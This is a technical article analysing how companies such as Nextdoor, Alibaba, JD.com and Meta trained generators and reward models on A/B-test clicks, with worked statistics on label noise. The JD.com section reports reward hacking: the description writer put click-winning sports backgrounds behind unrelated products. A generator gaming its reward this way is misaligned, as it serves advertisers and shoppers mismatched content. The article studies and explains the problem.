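where *p* is the true CTR and *n* the number of sends in each arm. To put numbers into this formula, assume a true CTR of 5% and 300 sends per arm. Neither figure comes from Nextdoor, which did not specify whether its minimum of 300 applied to each arm or to both together. Under these assumptions, each arm should get about 15 clicks, with a standard deviation of nearly 4. A result of 16 clicks against 14 gives a ratio of 1.14, which is enough to name a winner. Two equally good lines would get a winner about 77% of the time. If the 300 sends covered both arms, the smallest tests would have had about 150 in each, and nearly nine in ten such pairs would get one.

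The table shows what the same margin does with more sends, still at an assumed CTR of about 5%.

| Sends per arm | Winner named when both CTRs are 5.0% | Winner named when they are 5.0% and 5.5% | Wrong winners among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 77% | 78% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 47% | 57% | 12% |
| 20,000 | 2% | 50% | almost none |

With 300 sends per arm and true rates of 5.0% and 5.5%, choosing the line with the higher observed CTR would be wrong 39% of the time. The margin reduces this only to 36% and discards about a fifth of the pairs. With 20,000 sends per arm, the higher observed CTR would identify the better line 99% of the time, so the margin unnecessarily discards half the pairs. A fixed margin is useful for ignoring differences too small to matter commercially. To guard against chance, it would have to widen when there are few clicks and narrow when there are many, as a significance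 test does.

### Pointwise and pairwise reward models

The team fine-tuned language models on these labels in two ways. A pointwise model takes the post and one subject line and predicts whether that line is a winner. A pairwise model takes the post and both lines and predicts which one won. The standard Bradley–Terry reward model scores one line at a time, like the pointwise model, but learns from the difference between two scores, like the pairwise model.

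A pairwise model can weigh two lines against each other. However, its answer may change if the lines swap places in the prompt, and comparing every pair among ten drafts takes 45 predictions. A pointwise model needs only ten, but each label depends on a competing line that isn't normally in the model's input, so a decent line may be labeled a loser because it faced an excellent one. This probably mattered little at Nextdoor, because the rule took its line from the post, and the pointwise model's input included the post.

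| Method of prediction | Share of labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Pointwise model, best version | 66.85% |
| Pairwise model, best version | 64.98% |
| Always "rule-based" | 60% |
| Language model without fine-tuning | 42.5% |
| Always "ChatGPT" | 40% |

Without fine-tuning, the model did worse than chance and only slightly better than always choosing ChatGPT's line. Its general knowledge of good subject lines was a poor guide to what Nextdoor's users would click on. Fine-tuning added 24 percentage points, but most of that gain only brought the model up to the 60% it could have scored without reading the subject lines.

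The pointwise model is 1.9 points more accurate than the pairwise one. On a test set of 1,000 posts, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. On 5,000 posts, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the gap would be more convincing. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for advertisements at Meta.

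Small differences in clicks are hard to predict, so an accuracy of 67% is better than it sounds. *LOLA* (2024) tested language models on 17,681 A/B tests of headlines from the news publisher Upworthy, and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

Errors in the labels also limit the score. If we again assume 300 sends per arm and a CTR of about 5% in every test, and the better line always has a CTR a tenth higher, someone who always knew the better line would match only 64% of the labels. With a difference of a fifth, they would match about 75%. The reward model scored above 64%, so many of Nextdoor's tests must have had larger differences or more clicks than the first example assumes.

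Accuracy also gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, although their consequences differ. When the reward model predicted a win for ChatGPT, it was right 67% of the time (its precision), but it identified only 37% of ChatGPT's actual wins (its recall). Since ChatGPT won on 40% of the labelled posts, these figures imply that the model chose ChatGPT's line on about 22 of every 100 posts and was right on 15 of them. It kept the rule-based line on the other 78, missing 25 of ChatGPT's 40 wins.

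### Learning which generator wrote the line

Every pair in the data set compared the same two generation strategies, which makes it difficult to separate a subject line's quality from the strategy that produced it. A line that breaks off mid-sentence probably came from the rule, and the rule usually won. A model could therefore learn to reward broken-off sentences even if users dislike them.

To see what the data can and cannot teach, split the reward into two parts:

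$$r(x,y)=g(x,s)+h(x,y).$$

Here *s* is the strategy that produced line *y*, *g* is how well that strategy generally suits post *x*, and *h* is whatever the particular wording adds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that ChatGPT's line wins are

$$\big[g(x,\text{ChatGPT})-g(x,\text{rule})\big]+\big[h(x,y_{\text{ChatGPT}})-h(x,y_{\text{rule}})\big].$$

A reward model can predict many labels from the first bracket alone. A model that learns only that the rule usually wins scores 60%. The best model scored about 7 points more, so it must have learned something about when ChatGPT wins, but it may have learned this from the post. In the grey cat example, a model can predict from the greeting at the start that the rule-based line will do badly, without evaluating ChatGPT's wording.

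Random assignment of users does not solve this problem, because each test still compares only whole subject lines. A simple check would be to train another model on the posts alone. If that model also reached 67%, the wording would have contributed nothing to the predictions. Tests between two ChatGPT lines for the same post would be more useful, because *g* would be the same for both and only the wording could distinguish them.

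*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows how strongly training can pick up a marker that is only correlated with winning. Loghmani paired answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and labeled the one with the higher user score as the winner. Answers posted on Mondays tend to score higher, apparently because the site is busier early in the week. Loghmani then added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained language models on the pairs.

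The word "Happy" appeared in 1.1% of the model's answers before training, 13.7% after training by imitation, and 21.2% after DPO. The imitation figure is close to the one in seven expected if the model reproduced the mix in its data. The greeting had no effect on how good an answer was, but DPO made it more common than it was in the data.

Nextdoor's case is less extreme because users did click more on the rule-based lines on average. But the features that identify a rule-based line may not be the ones that attracted the clicks, so a generator trained to maximise the learned reward could imitate the wrong features.

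The team also tried fine-tuning the generator on the preferred subject lines, counting ties as preferred. This failed because most of the fine-tuned model's lines were copies of the rule-based ones. Loghmani's figures for imitation suggest that a model trained to imitate examples tends to reproduce their mix, which may explain the copying, since the rule had produced the winner on 60% of the posts with a winner. The model may therefore have learned its task well, but its output was of no use to Nextdoor, which could already produce rule-based lines without a language model.

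Training only on ChatGPT's winning lines would have prevented the copying, but it would have taught the model little about why those lines won, because the examples would have contained no losing lines for comparison.

### Results with users

Nextdoor left ChatGPT unchanged and used the reward model to decide when to send ChatGPT's subject lines. If the reward model rejected a line, users got the rule-based one instead. The paper calls this rejection sampling. The team measured the effect in sessions (visits to Nextdoor), a broader measure than email clicks.

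| Subject lines sent | Change in sessions compared with the rule alone |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, asked to write an engaging line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT, asked to extract a line from the post | −2.8% |
| ChatGPT or the rule, chosen by the reward model | +1% |

*Large Language Models for Social Networks* reports that better prompts recovered more than half of the initial loss but stopped improving results after a few rounds. The team thought generated text often lacks the authenticity of what people write themselves, which would explain why ChatGPT did better when it had to use the neighbour's own words. A simpler explanation could also fit, since extracted lines are closer to the rule-based lines and so have less room to do worse than them.

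The reward model turned a loss into a gain even though it was right only two thirds of the time. A rough calculation shows how. Suppose ChatGPT's line raises sessions by some amount *w* on posts where it wins and lowers them by the same amount where it loses, and suppose the labelled posts are typical. Always sending ChatGPT's line then changes sessions by (0.40 − 0.60)*w*. Setting this equal to −2.8% gives *w* = 14%. With the reward model choosing, ChatGPT's line goes out on 15% of posts where it wins and 7% where it loses, which gives

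$$(0.148-0.073)\times 14\%\approx 1.05\%.$$

This is almost exactly the measured gain. The match must be partly luck, because many labels are wrong and wins and losses are unlikely to be equally large. But a modest ability to choose between two generators is enough to explain the result. Under the same assumptions, choosing perfectly for every post would have gained 5.6%, so the reward model achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain.

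The team also tried best-of-N, with several ChatGPT drafts for each post, and found no further gain. This would be expected if the reward model had mainly learned which posts suit ChatGPT. Two ChatGPT drafts for the same post have the same *g*, so the model could rank them only by their wording, and its training data contained no comparisons between such drafts. There are other possible reasons. For example, drafts extracted from a short post may be nearly identical, so that even an accurate model would gain little by choosing among them.

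### Checking the reward model every day

A reward model trained on past clicks may become less accurate as users' tastes change. An update to ChatGPT could also reduce its accuracy by changing the subject lines it has to judge. Nextdoor therefore compares the model's predictions with new user data every day and retrains the model when accuracy drops.

Such a check needs random groups of users who keep receiving each version whatever the reward model recommends. If everyone received the chosen line, nobody would know how the rejected one would have performed. However, if 5% of users always got ChatGPT's extracted lines, their sessions would be about 3.8 points lower than everyone else's. That would reduce the company's total sessions by about 0.2%, a fifth of the gain from using the reward model.

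Daily accuracy figures also vary by chance. With 100 labelled posts, an accuracy of 67% has a standard error of 4.7 points, so a fall to 62% on one day could easily be chance. With 1,000 posts the standard error is 1.5 points, and the same fall would be a clear sign that accuracy had changed.

The reward model's accuracy can really fall without the model becoming less useful. Its reported precision and recall imply that it correctly identifies 37% of ChatGPT's wins and about 88% of the rule's. Suppose ChatGPT improves and wins half of the posts instead of 40%, while those two rates stay the same. The model's accuracy falls from about 67% to 62%, but the accuracy of always answering "rule-based" falls further, from 60% to 50%. The model's advantage over that answer therefore grows from about 7 points to 12. A monitoring system should track the advantage over the simplest alternative as well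 as accuracy.

Retraining keeps the model up to date, but it does not separate the effect of wording from the effect of the generator if the new pairs come from the same two strategies. To separate them, Nextdoor would have to add other strategies or test different subject lines from the same strategy.

### Training the generator to improve a line

Nextdoor's attempt to fine-tune its generator failed, but Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra had more success in *Causal Alignment* (2024) fine-tuning language models on the results of A/B tests of marketing emails. According to Loghmani, their models' subject lines had higher click-through rates than lines written by people.

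Lee describes the trained model as a "policy improvement operator". In reinforcement learning, policy improvement replaces the current way of acting with a better one. For subject lines, such a model would rewrite an existing line to get more clicks. A/B tests are a natural source of training examples because each one provides a weaker line to start from and a stronger line to aim for.

Training on rewrites of this kind would avoid the fault in Nextdoor's fine-tuning, which is that a model trained to imitate winners can do well by copying whichever strategy wins most often. To turn the loser into the winner, the model has to learn what changed between the two lines, because returning its input unchanged is always wrong. Wrong labels would still teach it to make lines worse. It would also still be vulnerable to pairs that always compare the same strategies. If rule-based lines usually beat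 ChatGPT's, for example, the easiest improvement to learn is to rewrite every line in the style of the rule.

In a later experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?*, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu worked with an online wine retailer and used a language model trained on five years of its most successful emails, without the alternatives those emails had beaten. The model's emails performed about as well as those written by people and cost far less to produce. The two projects differ in too many ways to show that learning from comparisons explains their different results, but matching the existing writers is roughly what one would expect from a model that imitates their best work.

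In a test that reached more than a million users, the online marketplace Mercari used a language model to improve and personalise email subject lines. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) calls the results encouraging but not definitive.

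## Product titles at Alibaba and product images at JD.com

A shopping platform has millions of products, each with a title and an image, so it can run far more comparisons than a neighbourhood network can. In 2025, researchers at two Chinese platforms described how they trained generators on the results of such comparisons. The Alibaba team used DPO to train a model that writes titles directly on its test results. The JD.com team trained a reward model on clicks, then used it to label pairs of images that no shopper had seen.

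### A first attempt that lost to human titles

In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the titles of products advertised on Alibaba's shopping platform. Each product already had a title written by its merchant or the platform's staff, which gave the team a baseline to beat.

They began with Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and sampled several draft titles from it for each product. In a two-week A/B/n test on a million products, the platform showed the human-written title and the drafts with equal probability. Generating more drafts per product raised the chance that at least one would beat the human title, but the share of drafts that beat it fell from 41.0% to 25.9%, and the drafts repeated each other more.

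The team then used DPO to train the model on 50,000 pairs in which a draft had beaten the human title. In a new A/B test, the trained model's titles beat the human ones on only 42.1% of products. In a later test, titles from the same language model with a simple prompt and no DPO training won on 41.0%, so training on the pairs had improved the titles very little.

Chen and colleagues blamed label noise. Most products get few page views in two weeks, so a single click can decide the winner. To check this, they grouped the pairs by the product's page views and trained a separate model on each group. They then tested each model on a separate set of high-traffic pairs, measuring how often it gave the winning title a higher probability than the losing one.

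| Page views per product in the training pairs | Accuracy on high-traffic pairs |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 52.3% |
| 101 to 500 | 54.9% |
| More than 500 | 57.6% |

Only a small fraction of products got more than 500 views, so the best labels were probably also the fewest, which makes the pattern more convincing. But 500 views split equally among six titles is still only about 83 views each and, at a CTR of 3%, two or three clicks. With so few clicks, a title whose true CTR is a tenth higher than its rival's would still lose about 46% of the time.

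### Better drafts and a repeated test

For the second attempt, the team changed how it produced the drafts. It collected strong titles from experts and past campaigns, and GPT-4 wrote tips for imitating each one, such as opening with the main selling point in brackets. For each new product, a search found the five most relevant examples, and a fine-tuned Qwen model wrote one title in the style of each. About half of these drafts beat the human title, regardless of how many drafts the team requested per product.

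The platform tested a million candidate titles, five drafts for each of 200,000 products, against the human titles for two weeks on 5% of its traffic. At the same time, a second group of the same size, which Chen and colleagues call the AA group, saw the same titles under the same settings. This A/A test repeats the whole experiment on different traffic, so chance should explain any disagreement between the two sets of results.

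A candidate that had a higher CTR than the human title in the first group became the winner of a preference pair, with the human title as the loser. This gave 500,000 pairs. Write Δ for a candidate's lead in CTR over the human title, *i* for the product and *k* for the candidate. Each pair then gets a weight with two factors:

$$\text{gain}_i^{(k)}=m\,\frac{\Delta_i^{(k)}}{\max_{k'}\Delta_i^{(k')}},\qquad \text{confidence}_i^{(k)}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the candidate also wins in the AA group,}\\ 0.5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

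The team set *m* to 2.5. The training loss is the ordinary DPO loss of each pair multiplied by its weight and added up:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{i,k}\text{gain}_i^{(k)}\cdot\text{confidence}_i^{(k)}\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}.$$

(The printed version has an extra minus sign, which would train the model towards the losers.)

Suppose two candidate titles for a kettle beat the human title by 1.0 and 0.4 percentage points, giving them gains of 2.5 and 1.0. If the first lead disappears in the AA group and the second remains, the weights become 1.25 and 1.0, so the contradicted result still gets more weight than the confirmed one.

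The gain factor divides by the product's largest lead, so the best candidate for every product gets a gain of 2.5, whether it led by two points or by 0.02 points. On products with few views, the largest lead is also the one most likely to be large by chance. The constant *m* multiplies every weight equally, so it acts more like a higher learning rate than a way to favour some pairs over others.

### What the repeat buys

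The AA group doubles the traffic that each label needs. Suppose each group's result is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the other's. Both results are then right on 49% of pairs and wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. When they agree, they are right 49/58 of the time, or about 84%.

On the other 42% of pairs, one group is right and the other is wrong, with nothing to show which. The labels on these pairs are no better than chance, but Alibaba's rule still gives them half their weight. Ignoring gain, wrong labels make up 30% of the total weight if every pair counts equally, 25% under Alibaba's rule, and 16% if these pairs are dropped.

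The same traffic could also have gone into a single, larger test. With the clicks of both groups added together, the error rate would fall from 30% to about 23% on all pairs. However, a single large test would not reveal how noisy the labels are, and a repeat does. If each group is wrong with probability *e*, the share of pairs on which they agree is

$$a=(1-e)^2+e^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e=\tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{2a-1}\big).$$

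Agreement on 58% of pairs implies an error rate of 30%, and agreement on 82% implies 10%, so a company can estimate its label noise without knowing which labels are wrong. The formula somewhat underestimates the average error rate if some pairs are noisier than others. Chen and colleagues had the data for this calculation but did not publish the agreement rate.

Repeating the test with a second group reveals only chance errors. Both groups saw the same titles during the same two weeks, so a title that attracts clicks with a misleading promise should win in both.

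### Keeping only the titles that won

The team discarded every comparison that the human title won, which makes the training data look more informative than they are. Suppose all six titles for a product are equally good. The human title would then come first on about one product in six, and at least one candidate would beat it on the rest. On average, half the candidates would win. With a million candidates, chance alone would produce about half a million winning pairs, which is the number the team obtained. The number of pairs is therefore not evidence that they contained real information, although the later results show that they did.

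A human title that performs badly by chance also affects several pairs, because all five candidates are compared with it. If the six titles are equally good, the human title comes last on one product in six. Those products contribute five pairs each and together account for a third of all the pairs.

Selecting winners also means that the generated title wins every pair. A model could therefore predict all of Alibaba's labels by recognising which title was generated, the same kind of shortcut that could predict many of Nextdoor's labels from the strategy that had written a line. DPO can lower its loss on every pair by making human-style titles less likely, but the model would learn little from this about how to write a good title, especially since the team had already fine-tuned the reference model on candidates. Only the gain factor has information about which candidates did better than others.

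The experiment could have supplied better pairs. Five candidates per product allow ten comparisons between generated titles, or two million in total, and both titles in each comparison come from the same source. The half million comparisons that a candidate did not win could have supplied examples of what to avoid.

### Results for the titles

The team evaluated each method on a million new products. For two weeks, it compared one generated title per product with the human-written title, again on 5% of traffic.

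| Method | Products on which it beat the human title | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitation of the most relevant example | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on each product's best winning title | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO, all pairs weighted equally | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO, weighted by confidence | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| DPO, weighted by confidence and gain | 60.2% | +4.76% |

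With a million products, chance would move these win rates by only about 0.05 percentage points, so the ranking is reliable. The win rates probably understate the real differences, because noise in the individual comparisons pulls them towards 50%. If 30% of those comparisons had the wrong winner, an observed win rate of 60% would mean the generated title was better on about 75% of products.

Weighting by confidence raised the win rate by 2.5 points and CTR by only 0.3. Weighting by gain raised the win rate less, by 1.7 points, but CTR more, by about 1, as one would expect because gain favours large leads over frequent ones.

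Weighting still explains only a small part of the recovery from the first attempt. DPO without weights went from 42.1% to 56.0%, and the weights added 4 points more. Between the two attempts, the team collected ten times as many pairs and replaced the random drafts with much better ones. Imitation alone, with no training on the new clicks, reached 48.7%. The paper has no test with 50,000 of the new pairs or 500,000 of the old kind, so the effects of quantity and quality can't be separated.

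Alibaba has used the system on its full traffic since late 2024. Chen and colleagues report that CTR is 1.11% higher and revenue per thousand views 1.02% higher than with human titles. The CTR gain is less than a quarter of the gain in the test, and they do not explain the difference. If advertisers pay for each click, revenue rises with clicks whether or not shoppers buy anything, so the revenue gain may only reflect the higher CTR.

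### JD.com's reward model

The Alibaba team chose DPO partly because it considered delayed and noisy click data a poor basis for an explicit reward model. A team at JD.com had trained such a model a few months earlier. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that puts new backgrounds behind product photos. A language model that can also read images writes a short description of a background based on the product photo, and an image generator paints that background around the product. Of these two models, the team trained only the language model, because changing the description altered the image much more than fine-tuning the image generator did.

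The reward model started from the same language model, which had first been trained on 1.2 million online shopping examples. It receives two advertising images for one product, side by side, along with the product's title, category and other details. Comparing images of the same product matters because a water bottle and an office chair have very different CTRs regardless of the image background.

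The model has two outputs, a probability for each image that it has the higher CTR and an estimate of both CTRs. Write *p*ᵢ for the probability it gives to the actual winner of pair *i*, **c**ᵢ for the two measured CTRs and **ĉ**ᵢ for the estimates. The loss adds a classification term and a regression term:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i+\lambda_2\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\hat{\mathbf c}_i-\mathbf c_i\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda_1=1,\ \lambda_2=0.5.$$

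The first term treats narrow and wide wins alike, while the second keeps the size of the gap, which a plain preference pair discards. After training, the system uses only the classification output. Like Nextdoor's pairwise model, it compares two items directly.

On JD.com's data, the reward model picked the image with the higher CTR in 58.6% of test pairs. Without the regression term it scored 58.2%, or about six fewer of the 1,528 pairs. Product titles and other details helped more, adding 1.8 percentage points. Since these details are the same for both images in a pair, they must help the model learn which kind of background suits which product.

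General-purpose language models did little better than guessing, and newer ones have done no better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, repeated the test at JD.com with 9,887 pairs of images. Models from OpenAI and Google scored between 47% and 50%, while a model trained on JD.com's clicks scored 59.6%.

Noise in the labels limits all these scores. The 2025 team required at least 50 views per image for its 1.15 million training pairs, and at least 1,000 for the test pairs. In *One Size, Many Fits*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later measured CTRs of about 1.5% on the platform. At that rate, an image with 50 views gets less than one click on average. The training pairs also had to differ in CTR by at least 1%, but with so few clicks, that rule removes little except ties. The test labels are noisy too. If the true CTRs were 1.5% and 1.65% and each image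 had exactly 1,000 views, a judge who always picked the better image would match only about 61% of the labels. With true CTRs of 1.5% and 2.0%, the figure would be about 82%.

### Did the clicks come from random assignment?

The team also trained and tested its reward model on a public data set from Alibaba, where it scored 56.2%. Wang, Liu and colleagues collected the data in the summer of 2020 and describe them in *A Hybrid Bandit Model with Visual Priors for Creative Ranking* (2021). Each time an advertised product came up, the system picked one of its images at random. For each product, the researchers kept only data from the period when all its images were running, so that a holiday could not favour one of them. The system randomised images by view, not by user, so one shopper could see several images of the same product. The data set has 215 million views of 1.7 million images, an average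 of about 126 views per image.

For JD.com's own data, Chen, Feng and colleagues state only that the clicks cover one month. They don't explain how the platform decided which image to show to whom. If it showed some images more often on busy pages or to shoppers who were more likely to click, part of the difference in CTR between images reflects placement or audience. The higher accuracy on JD.com's data may therefore come from the richer product details, from patterns in how the platform distributed the images, or from both.

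### Labelling images that no user has seen

Once it had a reward model, the team no longer needed shoppers to produce preference pairs. The training loop works as follows:

1. The description writer produces two background descriptions for a product.
2. The image generator turns each description into an advertising image.
3. The reward model picks the image that it expects to get the higher CTR.
4. The description behind that image becomes the winner of a preference pair, and the other becomes the loser.
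5. After a pass through all the products, DPO updates the description writer, and the loop starts again with new descriptions.

With 32,000 products and five passes, the loop produces up to 160,000 labelled pairs. Showing each image in those pairs to 1,000 people would have taken up to 320 million views. The loop also avoids a weakness of Alibaba's pairs, because the model being trained generates both images in each pair.

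The team saw a version of reward hacking. If a sports background wins clicks for running shoes, the description writer may start to put similar backgrounds behind cosmetics. Advertising professionals checked 1,000 products after each stage of training and found that the background suited the product in 84.2% of cases before DPO and 59.7% after five passes.

The team's remedy was a second kind of pair, which needs neither clicks nor the reward model. It keeps the winning description *y*_w and changes the product. In one version the computer hides 75% of the product photo, and in the other it swaps in text from a different product. With *x* for the real product and *x̃* for the altered one, the additional loss is

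$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{product}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid \tilde x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid \tilde x)}\right).$$

This loss falls when training makes the description more likely for its own product than for the altered one. Proposing a running track for every product doesn't reduce the loss, because the description's likelihood rises equally for both products. With these pairs added, 79.8% of backgrounds still suited the product after five passes.

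The formula looks like DPO, but the derivation of DPO does not apply because the two outputs in a pair come from different inputs, so the term β log *Z*(*x*) does not cancel. The additional loss is a practical way to tie descriptions to products and is not derived from a model of what shoppers prefer.

### Results for the images

In a one-week online test with over 10 million views, the full method raised CTR by 7.4% compared with the same generator before preference training. Without the additional pairs, the gain was 5.7%. Professionals had removed mismatched images before the test, so shoppers never saw plain DPO's worst results. When the team replaced its reward model with each of two older ones, the gain fell to 3.9% and 3.7%, which suggests that a better reward model produces a better generator.

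These gains are uncertain for two reasons. If five versions shared the 10 million views equally at a CTR of 1.5%, the difference between any two versions' gains would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and the gap between 7.4% and 5.7% is only about twice that. The platform also chose which images to show with a multi-armed bandit, a rule that gradually gives more views to images with more clicks, so the reported gains reflect both the quality of the images and the bandit's selection among them. In a separate A/B test with over 60 million views, adding the new images raised CTR by 2%.

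Later papers from JD.com retested the 2025 method as a baseline for newer ones. One of them, *AutoPP* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that generates whole posters, including text and layout as well as backgrounds.

| Test | What the 2025 method was compared with | Change in CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Feng and colleagues, bandit | Same generator before preference training | +7.4% |
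| Chen, Feng and colleagues, A/B test | Advertising without the new images | +2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Poster generator before preference training | Below zero |
| Lu and colleagues | A newer generator before preference training | +3.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | The advertisements' original images | +0.20% |

The figures differ mainly because they use different baselines. A gain over an untrained generator shows that the training worked, but sellers care whether the new image beats the one they already have. The 2025 method gained almost nothing over sellers' existing images.

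### What a separate reward model adds

DPO gives any text *y* an implicit reward, β log(π_θ(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)), so Alibaba's title-writing model could also have ranked new titles. An explicit reward model seems to be better at ranking new text. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that the implicit reward fits the training pairs about as well as an explicit reward model does, but is less accurate on new pairs, especially those unlike the training data.

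*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced the problem to surface wording. The researchers trained explicit and implicit rewards on the same pairs, with the same loss and the same six language models. The explicit rewards did better on paraphrased or translated answers, but the implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of the whole text, whereas the implicit reward adds up the probabilities of individual words. Training can therefore raise the implicit reward of "waterproof toothbrush" without raising that of "toothbrush you can rinse under the tap".

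A separate reward model is also easier to reuse. *Let AI Entertain You* used one to choose between two generators, and *PushGen* (2025) describes one that picks the best of several notifications written in different styles. Engineers can also combine a reward model's score with rewards for other goals. In *RELATE* (2026), rewarding ads that lead to purchases improved the business results but reduced the variety and quality of the texts. Adding rewards for variety and quality recovered part of the loss, but the business results then improved more slowly. With DPO alone, engineers would have to consider these goals when choosing the preference pairs.

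Reinforcement learning against a separate reward may also change the generator more than DPO does. In *AgenticGen* (2026), a study of video advertisements at TikTok, the generator trained with reinforcement learning won 61.0% of comparisons on expected performance, and the one trained with DPO won 54.2%. However, those comparisons were based on reward models' scores, which should favor a generator trained to maximize such scores.

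JD.com researchers have since disagreed about whether a reward model is worthwhile. Lu and colleagues kept one and gave it information about groups of shoppers, which made it 4.7% more accurate than the 2025 version. They then generated a different image for each group and raised CTR by 5.5% over the untrained generator, compared with 3.4% for the 2025 method.

Fan and colleagues labelled pairs of posters by measured clicks in a ten-day randomised experiment. The posters in each pair differed only in background, text or layout, so the difference in clicks can be attributed to that element. DPO on 50,000 such pairs raised CTR by 3.1%, and a version that gives more weight to the words describing the changed element raised it by 4.5%.

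Zhang and colleagues also rejected a learned reward, because an accuracy of about 58% seemed too low. They used 68,704 pairs with real clicks to train a model that suggests edits to existing images, and the edits raised CTR by 6.9% over the original images. It is unclear whether the real clicks caused this gain, since plain DPO on the same pairs gained only 0.7%, and edits suggested by Google's Gemini, without this training, gained 5.5%.

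A reward model's guess about which of two images is better can be more accurate than a small click test of that pair. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues had about 20 million views, or fewer than 150 for each image in their pairs. With true CTRs of 1.5% and 1.65%, a comparison of that size finds the better image only about 54% of the time. It would take about 650 views per image to reach 58.6%. A reward model can do better because it draws on a million earlier pairs, whose chance errors largely cancel out. Its own errors do not cancel in the same way. If it overrates sports backgrounds, it will do so in every pair it labels, and the generator will learn to produce them.

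## Advertising text at Meta

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Daniel Jiang, Alex Nikulkov and colleagues, describes Meta's system. Meta had about 7 million training pairs, six times as many as JD.com. People had written both texts in every pair, so the reward model could not predict labels by recognising which generator had written a text. At Nextdoor and Alibaba, a reward model could predict many labels that way.

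The reward model serves a Facebook tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types an ad's text, and a language model suggests variations. The advertiser can run up to five versions, edit the suggestions or ignore them. The first version of the tool, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate rewritten ads. Jiang and colleagues wanted to train the next version on clicks.

### Pairs from advertisers' own texts

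Advertisers could already submit several texts of their own for the same ad, using a feature called Multiple Text Options. For example, a bicycle shop might run one photo with two texts, one about a free first service and the other about weekend rides. The photo, title and target audience are identical, so only the text differs.

The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that had at least 2,000 impressions (views) on Facebook. It paired texts from the same ad and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. The published rule requires no minimum gap between the two rates and no significance test. The feature also favours texts that do well, so the platform did not assign texts to viewers at random.

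Pairs from the same ad share texts, so they also share chance errors, and 7 million pairs therefore contain less information than 7 million separate tests would. The reward model also learned only from human-written texts, although it was used to score texts written by a language model.

### Why the team used pairs

Jiang and colleagues also tried a pointwise model, which predicts a text's CTR directly. It was worse at ranking similar texts. The likely reason is that a CTR depends on much more than the text. For text *y* in ad *x*, write

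$$\log \mathrm{CTR}(x,y)=a(x)+q(x,y)+\text{chance error},$$

where *a* is the effect of the image, audience and industry, and *q* is the effect of the text. Suppose *a* has a standard deviation of 0.5 across ads and *q* one of 0.1, so that CTRs typically vary by about 50% between ads and 10% between texts. The text then accounts for only 4% of the real variation. A model can predict CTRs well by learning that restaurants get more clicks than estate agents, without learning anything about writing. In a pair from the same ad, *a* is the same on both sides and cancels.

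Nextdoor's pointwise model did not have this problem because it predicted whether a subject line had won, and the comparison that produced that label had already removed the effect of the post. This may be why it did at least as well as the pairwise model.

### What 57% accuracy means

Meta's reward model picked the winner in about 57% of held-out pairs. Label noise limits how high this score can be, as it did at Nextdoor and JD.com.

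To find the accuracy of a perfect model, let *d* be the true relative difference in CTR between two texts and *e* the chance error in measuring it. The label is the sign of *d* + *e*, and a perfect model predicts the sign of *d*. Assume that *d* and *e* are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations τ and *s*. Then *u* = *d*/τ and *v* = *e*/*s* are independent standard normal variables, so the point (*u*, *v*) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.

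Take the case where the first text is truly better, so *u* is positive and the direction lies between −90° and 90°. The label is correct when τ*u* + *sv* is positive, which means that the direction is above −arctan(τ/*s*). The share of directions that meet this condition is

$$\text{ceiling}=\frac{\pi/2+\arctan(\tau/s)}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\tau}{s}.$$

The other case is symmetrical and gives the same answer. For two texts with *n* impressions each and a CTR near *p*, the formula used for Nextdoor's CTR ratios simplifies to

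$$s\approx\sqrt{\frac{2(1-p)}{np}}.$$

At a CTR of 3% and Meta's minimum of 2,000 impressions, each text gets about 60 clicks and *s* is 18%.

| Impressions per text | Chance error *s* | Ceiling if τ = 5% | Ceiling if τ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18% | 59% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 68% | 78% |
| 50,000 | 3.6% | 80% | 89% |

The two values of τ are assumptions because Meta did not publish the spread of true differences. Many ads had far more than 2,000 impressions, so the top row describes the noisiest pairs.

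If the reward model's predicted differences are also normally distributed, the same geometry gives an estimate of how often the model picks the text that is really better. With 2,000 impressions and τ = 5%, a model that agrees with 57% of the labels would pick the better text about 80% of the time. With 50,000 impressions and τ = 10%, a model with the same label accuracy would pick it only 57% of the time. The published figure could therefore come from a strong model tested on very noisy labels or a weak model tested on clean ones. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs with many impressions would help distinguish these cases.

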